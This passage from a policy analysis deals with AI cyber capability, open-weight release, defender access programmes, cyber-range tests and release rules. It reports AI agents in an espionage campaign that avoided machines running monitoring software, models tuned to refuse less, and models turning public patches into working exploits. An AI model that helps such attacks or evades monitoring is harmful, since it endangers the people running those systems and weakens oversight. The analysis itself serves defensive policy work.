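| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and payments between banks |
| Open to | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government |
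| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals prove their identity with an official photo document, and organisations with their registration details. Higher tiers require stronger evidence. A small testing firm without recognised credentials can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with certificates in offensive security, and can show recent work for a client. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data, physical damage or election interference.

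Anthropic also sets rules for applicants' own security. An account with loosened filters is worth stealing, so even the lowest tier requires members to use a second login step and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second step must also resist phishing, and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys. Most members must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies.

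Default approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent research into flaws. A firm that tests its clients' networks needs separate permission for each service it sells, and its staff must review the results before the client sees them. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model their own instructions.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for turning an organisation away. Anthropic considers the laws of the country where the applicant operates, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are sensible for a company trying to keep a dangerous tool from spreading, but they mean that a competent defender may be turned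 away for reasons it can't change.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began with a limited group. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI widened it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Members in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to do defensive work and refuse less. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that by June OpenAI had made a later version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable. Anthropic's programme mainly adjusts the safeguards around its models, whereas OpenAI has also changed the model itself. Anyone who stole the weights of such a version would have fewer refusals to remove.

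Organisations that apply to OpenAI may have to describe their security work, the defensive tasks they plan and the accounts they will use. OpenAI states that approval is not automatic. A member's access depends on identity checks, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely, and members must stay within the approved scope. The answers and assurances in the application become part of the customer's contract with OpenAI, so an applicant who lies about the purpose risks breaking a contract as well as losing access.

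Verification can reach people whom Project Glasswing left out. An open-source maintainer with a paid Claude subscription can apply for Defense Access, which partly answers Z.ai's complaint that only chosen partners had strong defensive tools. But an independent researcher who writes exploits to prove that flaws are real may need Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another route, in which defenders use Mythos 5 through Anthropic's security product or partners' tools. More people can then benefit from the model without each having direct control of it.

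The programme might have helped Hugging Face if the company had joined in advance. Waiting two days for an identity check is slow when an intrusion spreads over a weekend. Anthropic also warns that some legitimate requests from approved members will still be refused by mistake. A company that won't send stolen credentials to an outside provider would still want its own model.

### Whether filters also hold back rivals

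Safeguards on a closed model might affect the open models trained on its answers. The Decoder suggested that this kind of training, called distillation, may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at developing exploits than the leading American models. Filters could have caused this gap. If they block exploit writing, the answers a developer collects will contain plenty of ordinary programming but few good exploits, and a model trained on them would be good at programming but weak at writing exploits.

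K3 partly fits this description. It produced no exploit that ran arbitrary code on ExploitBench, but Irregular found it much more dependable over long sessions than GLM-5.2. It kept track of an attack's progress, interpreted the output of its tools correctly and recovered from failed approaches. A model could learn all of these skills from ordinary coding sessions, which filters let through. Moonshot was also one of the three companies that Anthropic accused of distillation.

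Other evidence fits less well. K3 also lagged in mathematics, which developers don't filter to prevent hacking. A simpler explanation is that distilled models fall short of their teachers in most subjects. K3 also did not pick up the teacher's refusals. UK AISI / CAISI easily got it to attempt attacks, so if Moonshot did collect blocked answers, it must have discarded them or trained K3 not to refuse.

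*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) discussed Anthropic's accusations in April, soon after Anthropic began Project Glasswing and before it released Fable 5 with its wider safety margin. Some of the disputed exchanges therefore probably took place under looser filters. Moonshot may have collected more later, but no public evidence shows how much K3 learned from any closed model.

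A White House memorandum of 23 April stated that distilled models don't reproduce the full performance of the original and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic's main argument is that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, with the security skills of GLM-5.1 as an example. If a distilled model can outdo its teacher at some tasks, then a filter on the teacher doesn't limit the student to what the filtered teacher can do.

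Later results make such a ceiling look even less likely. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, about a month after K3's release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained it on security tasks in controlled environments. The model more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, though it was still about 24 points behind Claude Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes its general knowledge as less impressive, with a score of 42.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, behind some older closed models. Its exploit skill therefore rose sharply while it still trailed in general knowledge, which security filters barely affect. Filtered distillation should produce roughly the opposite pattern.

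A developer with suitable tasks and enough computing power doesn't need a closed model to demonstrate solutions, because its own model can learn them through practice. Kimi K3.1 Pro made up most of K3's shortfall on Moonshot's exploit test, even without the security data Moonshot had identified, and matched Mythos 5 on the AI Security Institute's new cyber ranges.

Filters may still have weakened K3. Z.ai and Moonshot may have filled the gap by other means, in which case the filters delayed them by a few months and made them pay for their own training. A closed developer could measure the effect by training two copies of a small model, one on answers its existing model gave with the filters on and the other on answers it gave with them off. If the second copy wrote much better exploits and the two were equally good at ordinary programming, filters would have some value against distillation.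 The developer would then have to give both copies the kind of security practice that GLM-5.3 received and compare them again, to see whether any of the difference remained.

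## What open release adds for attackers and defenders

A closed model's safeguards protect people only if the attackers it refuses to help have nothing as good to use instead. Open-weight models are an obvious substitute, so the marginal risk of releasing one depends on what attackers could already do without it.

Suppose an attacker's best existing option is worth *b*, after subtracting its price, the work of getting past any safeguards and the risk of arrest. If a new open-weight model is worth *v* on the same scale, its release adds

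max(*v* − *b*, 0)

for that attacker. An intelligence service with its own experts has a high *b* and may gain almost nothing from a model that greatly extends what a beginner can do. The same expression gives a defender's gain. It is small for a bank that already has verified access to a leading closed model, and larger for a volunteer maintainer who doesn't.

What open release adds depends heavily on what counts as an existing option. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so anyone who wants to misuse it has to get past OpenAI's safeguards. It caused no catastrophe when it launched, which is good evidence about a strong model with safeguards but much weaker evidence about the same ability without them. The launch therefore gives only limited support to a common argument, reported by Epoch AI, that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, which GPT-5.5 matched on a range of security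 tests.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The *frontier lag* is the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. AISI treats it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate, based on the 70 narrow tasks and on "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network. It tested two open-weight models, found the closed models with the most similar results, and counted the months between their releases.

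| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4 to 7 month range describes GLM-5.2, which was stronger than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in security even when it was released. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 kept up with its closed counterparts at all four levels of difficulty, so easy tasks alone can't explain the result.

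CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of security tests to place the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. This estimate is at the top of AISI's range, so the two together give little reason to think the lag was still shrinking over the summer.

The lag also depends on which ability is measured. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Kimi K3 finished it once in July, only three months later, but couldn't produce the kind of exploit that the leading closed models managed about half the time. An attacker who needs only one of these abilities doesn't have to wait for open models to gain the others.

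The open models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models on other companies' machines.

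Cheap models add most to attacks that rely on volume. Repeating a simple task against 10,000 systems would cost $125,000 with Opus 4.5 and $2,800 with V4-Pro, but saving $12 won't matter to someone who wants to break into one valuable target. V4-Pro is the weaker of the two open models, so this saving applies to tasks well below the frontier.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on the new ranges

The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Its post of 8 December partly answers that question by comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new ranges with better defences than the old one. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up and the results.

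| Range | Conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine and other basic protections | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no passwords, facing up-to-date machines and one deliberately vulnerable website | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none of 10, best attempt step 21 |
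| Zero Energy | No planted way in, and none known after a security review | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

The difference between three successes and two is too small to show that K3.1 Pro is the better attacker. With only ten attempts, its true success rate on Doing Life could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result of zero successes on Zero Energy is also uncertain, since a model that succeeds 22% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of failing 12 attempts in a row. On average, the two models reached almost the same point in the attack, which supports the institute's conclusion that they were comparable.

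K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed in November, so the lag stayed within the range AISI had estimated in July. However, the models attackers could download had become more capable. In July they could get one that usually stalled a third of the way through "The Last Ones", and by November they could get one that sometimes took over a small network protected by antivirus software.

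The comparison probably understates what the release added, because AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, a version ordinary customers cannot buy. It tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot sells it, and the model refused nothing. For an attacker without special access, the realistic alternative to K3.1 Pro was a filtered closed model or an older open one.

Martin quotes the institute's warning that neither Doing Life range "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network". Like AISI's earlier ranges, the networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also lacked the cloud services that many companies depend on. The tests didn't cover exploit development, the skill that Moonshot had tried to reduce.

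### What a successful attack costs

The institute put the cost of K3.1 Pro's successful attacks at about $42 each. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* makes clear that this is an average over successful runs only. An attacker has to pay for the failures too. If a successful run costs *s*, a failed run costs *f*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, there will be (1 − *p*)/*p* failures on average for every success. The expected cost of one success is therefore

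*s* + *f* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The institute gave no figure for failed runs. The table shows the result with *s* at $42 and three possible values of *f*.

| Cost of a failed run | Doing Life (3 in 10) | Doing Life Advanced (1 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| $21 | $91 | $231 |
| $42 | $140 | $420 |
| $84 | $238 | $798 |

Failed runs may well cost more than successful ones, because a stuck model can keep trying until it reaches its limit of 200 million tokens. The success rate on Doing Life is also uncertain, because there were few attempts. If failures also cost $42, the range of plausible success rates gives a cost of about $65 to $630 per success.

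Even the highest of these figures would be a small expense for a gang that extorts companies. Outside a simulation, the expense matters less than the risk that a failed attempt may alert the victim, who can then close the way in and investigate. A 30% success rate is therefore more useful against 100 careless small businesses than against one company that the attacker particularly wants to enter.

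### What novices can do

The ranges test what a model can do by itself, but much of the concern about open release is that it could help people who couldn't attack anything on their own. RAND, an American research organisation, had previously given novices and technically skilled users chatbots available in August 2025 and up to eight hours to solve hacking-contest challenges. The benefit from AI was too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

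Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened mainly when a program stopped responding. The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do work that most of their earlier participants could not.

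Between the studies, the models improved, and an agent that did the work replaced a chatbot that gave advice. A beginner using a chatbot has to understand each suggestion, try it and describe what happened, so the beginner's lack of skill limits the result. An agent does these steps itself while the beginner mostly waits. The earlier null result was therefore a sound measurement of chatbots, but it soon stopped being a good guide to AI in general.

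In the later work, however, the researchers ran the agent themselves and did not test novices, who might choose the wrong target, misread the result or give up during installation. The challenges also had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think contests of this kind will soon stop being useful and want tests with active defenders, who may have improved just as much.

The models in this study were closed, so the result shows what novices could do before any open model of that strength existed. It implies that open release adds less for novices than one might think, since a public closed model could already solve the challenges in April. But by June, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, while Anthropic's next Opus model consistently refused SaferAI's attack tasks. As closed models become stricter, the same open model adds more for novices because their alternatives get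 worse.

An uplift study could directly measure the marginal effect of open weights. It would give similar groups of beginners an open-weight agent, a closed agent with its safeguards on, or no agent, and have them attack a network that people are defending. The effect would be the difference in results between the two groups with agents.

### From a published fix to a working exploit

When maintainers of an open-source program fix a flaw, the fix often becomes public before users receive it. Anyone who can read code can then work out the flaw and attack people still running the old version. Security researchers call this delay the *patch gap*. Exploiting it used to take scarce expertise and a lot of time.

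In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could build such exploits before an update arrived. For each version of the Firefox browser, the model had at most 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, and none of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, refused or blocked it.

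The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, partly to build a realistic test environment, so the average for six successes was at least $16,700. An attacker starting from nothing would face some of those costs, but could then attack the next version for $1,000. This makes more financial sense for an organised group than for an individual.

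The six successes are also less independent than they look, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October, so the same method might have failed the following week. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after the researchers had spent roughly another $100,000, though they caution that a stronger open model or better instructions might succeed.

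Closed models could already do this kind of work before GLM-5.3's release. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that, in tests, Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Anthropic's generally available models could also write some exploits, but only with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3's release therefore added access, by letting people whom Anthropic would have blocked or never admitted attempt the same work.

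A simple calculation shows how much the speed of updates matters. Suppose a vendor issues an update every *T* days, maintainers publish repairs at random times in between, and writing an exploit takes *e* days. If *e* is less than *T*, the average time for which an attacker has a working exploit before the update comes out is

(*T* − *e*)² / 2*T*.

If *e* is greater than *T*, the attacker is always too late.

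| Time to write an exploit | Update every four weeks | Update every week |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 days | None |
| 2 days | 12.1 days | 1.8 days |
| 12 hours | 13.5 days | 3.0 days |

On these assumptions, a vendor that moves from monthly to weekly updates can more than make up for an attacker who speeds up from 14 days to two. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week. Few other programs do, and many users install updates late, so the real exposure is longer than the table shows. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship. They do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

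### Lambert's forecast after October

Lambert had predicted that an open model of Mythos's level would accelerate existing attacks, not cause a step change in risk. October 2026 was the first serious test of that prediction. Maintainers disclosed critical flaws that month, including one known as PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service where companies keep and manage their code. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions.

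Lambert doesn't treat the Binance case as strong evidence of a new kind of harm, because thefts from cryptocurrency companies were common long before these models. He thinks the trouble has so far been confined to people who run large digital services, but says this could change. This claim is narrower than "more or less fine" and easier to check, because failures of hospitals, payment systems or power supplies on an unusual scale would refute it.

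In *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, the French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 security flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws exploited has held steady at 1.4%, but the total has grown from below 50,000 to 100,000, so the number exploited has at least doubled, from fewer than 700 to 1,400. This looks like an acceleration in Lambert's sense. A step change would more likely raise the share, because attackers could exploit flaws that were once too difficult to use, or make each exploit much more damaging.

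These figures can't settle the dispute. Investigators often discover an attack months later, so the share for recent flaws may still rise. Defenders found many of the additional flaws, some of them with closed models, and the counts don't show which model anyone used. The figures also cover less than three months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights and only a couple of weeks after the release of K3.1 Pro's. Lambert's forecast has held up better so far than the predictions of disaster, but the period is too short to justify much confidence.

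### Attacks traced to open-weight models

The clearest public case is a spying operation that began on 17 October 2026, described in CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The security company links the group behind it to China. The group used AI agents running on a DeepSeek model and on another company's model that CrowdStrike didn't identify. Within 11 days, the group had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms.

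*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents that shared what they learned, changed course when blocked and avoided machines with monitoring software. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rate AISI estimated for V4-Pro on a cyber range, that many tokens would cost about $17, compared with roughly $1,200 for Claude Opus 4.6. The actual cost may have been quite different, since the intrusion may have had a different mix of text read and written from a range run, but it was clearly no obstacle for a spy agency.

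Accounts of the damage vary. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed intruder activity after break-ins at nine organisations, and password guessing and scans at twelve or more others. The headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) refers to 140 compromised targets. The two figures probably count different things, such as whole organisations and individual systems. The agents' success rate could be put at under 5% or about 70%, depending on which figure is used.

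The group had been active since 2021 without the agents, and CrowdStrike thinks it adopted them to gain access to more networks in less time, not for a new purpose. On that reading, the campaign is another example of acceleration, though the harm may be no less serious for the two Latin American foreign ministries that the group penetrated deeply.

It is much harder to say what open weights contributed. DeepSeek publishes its models but also sells access to them, so a model's name doesn't show whether an attacker downloaded it or paid for the service. If the group used DeepSeek's service, a closed model with equally weak controls would have worked just as well. A well-funded state group might also have managed with another model or more people.

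Investigators needed luck even to identify the model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the attackers' control server sometimes exposed its files, which let CrowdStrike recover records of the agents' work. Without those records, investigators would have had only the traces on the victims' machines, which can look much the same whichever model issued the commands. No government or victim had publicly confirmed CrowdStrike's account when Bot Mutiny summarised it in early November.

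Earlier in October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign that used the same agent software to steal data from financial institutions. CrowdStrike identified the software but not the people behind the campaign. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, describes a report from the security firm Kaspersky on Chinese-linked hackers who used a different agent platform. Several such campaigns became public within about a month, which suggests that the use of AI agents in attacks has spread beyond a single group.

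Closed models are overrepresented in public reports because their developers keep records of misuse, and the distortion could be large. Suppose attackers use open and closed models equally often. If developers of closed models notice and report 20% of the attacks that use their services, and investigators can name the model in only 2% of attacks that use open models, then about 91% of the public cases will involve closed models. The real detection rates are unknown, so published cases can't show which kind of model attackers use more often.

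Attackers can also use closed models without their own accounts. Data Governance Signal lists a November report from Google on attackers who use stolen credentials for AI services, and a report the same month from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Stolen access lowers the marginal risk of an open release because it already gives attackers some of what the release would. However, the account's owner or the provider can cut off stolen access, whereas a downloaded model keeps working.

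### What defenders gain

*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as potentially very useful to companies that want to check their systems for flaws, because open models often cost much less to use and can run on a company's own hardware. The largest models need so much hardware that a small company that wants to keep its code private may have to choose a weaker model or rent machines it trusts.

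Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on real software before releasing the weights. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. They included flaws in operating systems, browsers and network software, and some had existed for about 40 years.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models can help check neglected older systems, and the discovery of flaws that old supports it. Few specialists want to spend months on forgotten code, but a model can do that work. However, old software often has few or no maintainers, so there may be nobody to fix a reported flaw. An attacker can run the same model on the same public code and will tend to find many of the same flaws. Open release may therefore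 help attackers more than defenders when software is abandoned, unless someone also pays for repairs.

GLM-5.3's strengths favour defenders somewhat more than attackers. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which scores models on showing that a flaw exists, but did less well on other security tests. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to turn them into working exploits, a task at which GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5. K3.1 Pro's later results suggest that this gap between open and closed models may not last.

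Open weights also protect defenders from losing access to a model. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos under export controls. A security team in Europe or Asia that had built its work around Mythos would have had to stop. A government cannot cut off a team's access in this way if the team already holds a copy of GLM-5.3. Organisations with secure, verified access to the best closed models gain much less from this protection.

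Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in is the best-documented example of an open model doing defensive work that closed ones had refused. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, which Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls overstated. Delangue is right about fixes to widely used software, which protect everyone who installs them. Reconstructing an intrusion at one company helps that company greatly, but it helps others only to the extent that the company shares what it learned.

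Defenders may not always need the strongest general-purpose model. Cisco has released open-weight models built to find flaws in code. A small specialised model like these costs less to run privately than GLM-5.3, and would be less useful to attackers if it can find flaws but not exploit them or manage a long attack. Comparing such models with GLM-5.3 on the same private code would show how much of the defensive benefit depends on releasing frontier models.

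### What the head start is worth

The preparation time that the lag provides has value only if people use it to repair software. If defenders find a share *r* of the flaws that the coming open model could exploit, maintainers fix a share *f* of those, and users install a share *u* of the fixes, the head start removes

*r* × *f* × *u*

of the danger. With illustrative values of 80%, 50% and 70%, this comes to 28%. Finding every flaw would raise it to 35%, while fixing every flaw that defenders had found would raise it to 56%. Once defenders can find most flaws, better models for finding them help less than more people to check reports, write repairs and get them installed.

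Project Glasswing's record suggests that repair is the weak point. Fasano and colleagues describe its main achievement as finding more than 10,000 flaws. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public record and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the record, and the most dangerous flaws may have been fixed first. But the programme had by then been running for seven months, longer than the lag it was meant to exploit.

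The formula also counts every flaw equally, which can understate what defenders achieve. Modern attacks often need several flaws in sequence, and Mozilla's single repair on 27 October weakened a method that had worked on several versions of Firefox. Defenders who can tell which flaws many attacks depend on should fix those first. An open model could help them identify these flaws, since they can use it to attack their own software as an intruder would.

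OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, broke into Zero Energy in every run it completed, according to Faisal. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind closed ones, one with that ability would appear between January and April 2027. Martin reports that the NCSC also expects open models to match today's best closed models during 2027. A network with up-to-date software and no known weaknesses kept out K3.1 Pro in all 12 attempts, but those precautions may not be enough against its successors.

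## Release rules and what each assumes

If an open-weight developer has a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra ready in early 2027, it will have to decide whether to publish the weights. So far, developers have mostly made such decisions by their own rules. The table lists six rules that developers or their critics use or propose. A developer or government could combine several of them.

| Rule | Who uses or proposes it | What has to be true for it to work |
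|---|---|---|
| No open release above a set capability | Anthropic's arguments come closest | A test can place the limit, and nobody else publishes what one developer withholds |
| Worst-case testing before release | OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Testers can train a model about as well as attackers can |
| Release only behind the closed frontier | Moonshot | Defenders have already adjusted to what closed models can do |
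| Early access for defenders | Anthropic, OpenAI and, for two weeks, Z.ai | Maintainers repair the flaws within the head start |
| Duties on sites that host altered models | Hugging Face, in its own content policy | Sites can recognise dangerous copies |
| No special limits | Saxe, Uren and the signatories of Nvidia's letter | Attackers would get the capability anyway, or defenders gain at least as much |

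### A fixed ceiling on capability

Under a fixed ceiling, an evaluator tests each finished model, and the developer keeps the weights private if the score is above the ceiling. De Gregorio would limit particular capabilities instead of whole models. A model that consistently wrote working exploits for critical flaws could then fail, whatever it scored on other tests.

A rule that blocks release above a set capability score needs a score that means much the same to everyone, and current tests don't provide one. Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's runs on the same benchmark, the model completed a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. A ceiling of 30% would have blocked the release under Z.ai's figure but allowed it under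 Anthropic's.

The right limit also depends on how well people defend their systems. A working exploit for a browser that updates itself within days does less harm than one for factory equipment that its owner updates once a year. Özcan and colleagues would therefore ask whether a model is safe to release under current conditions, which lets the limit rise as defences improve. This is sensible, but it requires evaluators to measure the state of the world's defences as well as the model. If defences were worse than expected, lowering the limit would affect only future models, because the published ones would still be in circulation.

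If attack skill and coding skill go together, meeting a ceiling on attack skill means giving up a lot of coding skill. Moonshot tried to remove attack skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but most of it remained, so a developer who had to meet a strict ceiling would probably have to publish a weaker coding model or none. The evidence is even stronger against the assumption that other developers will hold back too, since Chinese companies have kept publishing stronger models.

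### Worst-case testing

In worst-case testing, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, testers modify the model as an attacker might and then measure its capabilities. Someone still has to choose the score above which the model should not be released.

The method assumes that testers can find roughly what attackers will find. Kimi K3 shows how this assumption can fail. In July, a tester who trained K3 on hacking challenges might have found little improvement, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. By October, Moonshot's broader training had raised the model's score on the company's exploit test from 33.3% to 81.0%. Any large developer could train a published model further in the same way and publish the result.

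A careful evaluator could allow for later improvement. If *m* is the worst score in testing, Δ the allowance and *T* the limit, the developer may publish when

*m* + Δ < *T*.

Without an allowance, the rule assumes that no one will ever do better than the testers did. If the allowance equalled K3's actual gain of 47.7 points and the limit were 80%, the rule would block any model that scored above 32.3%, including K3. A sensible allowance lies between these two and should depend on how long the evaluator wants the verdict to hold. Worst-case testing is therefore better evidence about the first months after a release than about the following years.

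Developers also don't always leave enough time for outside testing. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, eleven days after introducing the model. The AI Security Institute published its results on 8 December. If a developer is to use an outside test to decide whether to publish, the evaluator needs the model weeks earlier.

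De Gregorio suggests compensating developers for this delay with tax credits, grants or protection from some lawsuits if they test properly and report what they find. Developers could also label each model with the attack skills their tests revealed. These labels would help companies decide how quickly to patch their systems, but they could also help attackers choose a model.

### Staying behind the closed frontier

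Moonshot's limit is three months behind the closed frontier, so it rises each time a closed developer releases a stronger model. Results from the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges show how quickly the limit can rise.

| Closed model | Release | What it could do | Three-month limit reaches this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Finish "The Last Ones", a network with no defensive tools | July 2026 |
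| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Sometimes finish "Doing Life", a small network with antivirus software | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Break into "Zero Energy", which has no planted way in | December 2026 |

The table counts both Mythos models as public, although Anthropic restricted access to them. Excluding them would make some dates later but wouldn't change the pattern. Between July and December, the limit rose from attacking an undefended network to attacking one where a security review had found no way in, and nobody had to judge that the new level was safe for open release. OpenAI had placed Astra at its Critical level and released it with filters and monitoring. Under Moonshot's rule, that release also raises the limit for models without filters or monitoring.

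Anthropic's filters can add to the effect, because the company restricts Claude Fable 5 less as open models get stronger. Moonshot may publish more when closed models improve. Each company's rule is reasonable alone, but together the rules can keep loosening both companies' limits without either company deciding that the result is acceptable.

The three-month margin would also have changed little in 2026, because open models already trailed closed ones by four to seven months. To give defenders extra time, the margin would have to be longer than that lag, perhaps nine months. A developer who accepted such a margin would lose customers to competitors who didn't.

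Compliance is harder to check than the wording suggests. EconoTimes reports that the American testing centre CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the frontier, while Epoch AI's index put it six to seven months behind. In Anthropic's runs, Mythos Preview completed 56 exploits in 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 completed 50. That difference of 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3, is too small to establish which model is better at this task. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size would require more than 8,000 attempts per model. A workable rule would need to specify a clear margin in capability as well as in months.

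### Early access for defenders

Early access gives defenders the model first but sets no upper limit on capability, so it can be combined with any other release rule. Anthropic and OpenAI offer it by vetting users of their closed models. A developer of open-weight models can host the model for selected defenders before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did.

The head start defenders need depends on how fast maintainers fix flaws. At the pace in Project Glasswing's public record, about 31 fixes a month, repairing the 4,866 flaws still listed as open would take about 13 years. At ten times that pace, it would still take more than a year.

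Release could depend on a result instead of a date, such as the repair of 90% of the critical flaws that defenders have reported. This would fit the purpose of the delay better, but a developer's release would depend on outsiders' work, and a competitor could delay it by reporting more flaws. Money for maintainers would shorten the wait under either condition, and would also help if the weights were released on schedule.

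### Duties on sites that host altered models

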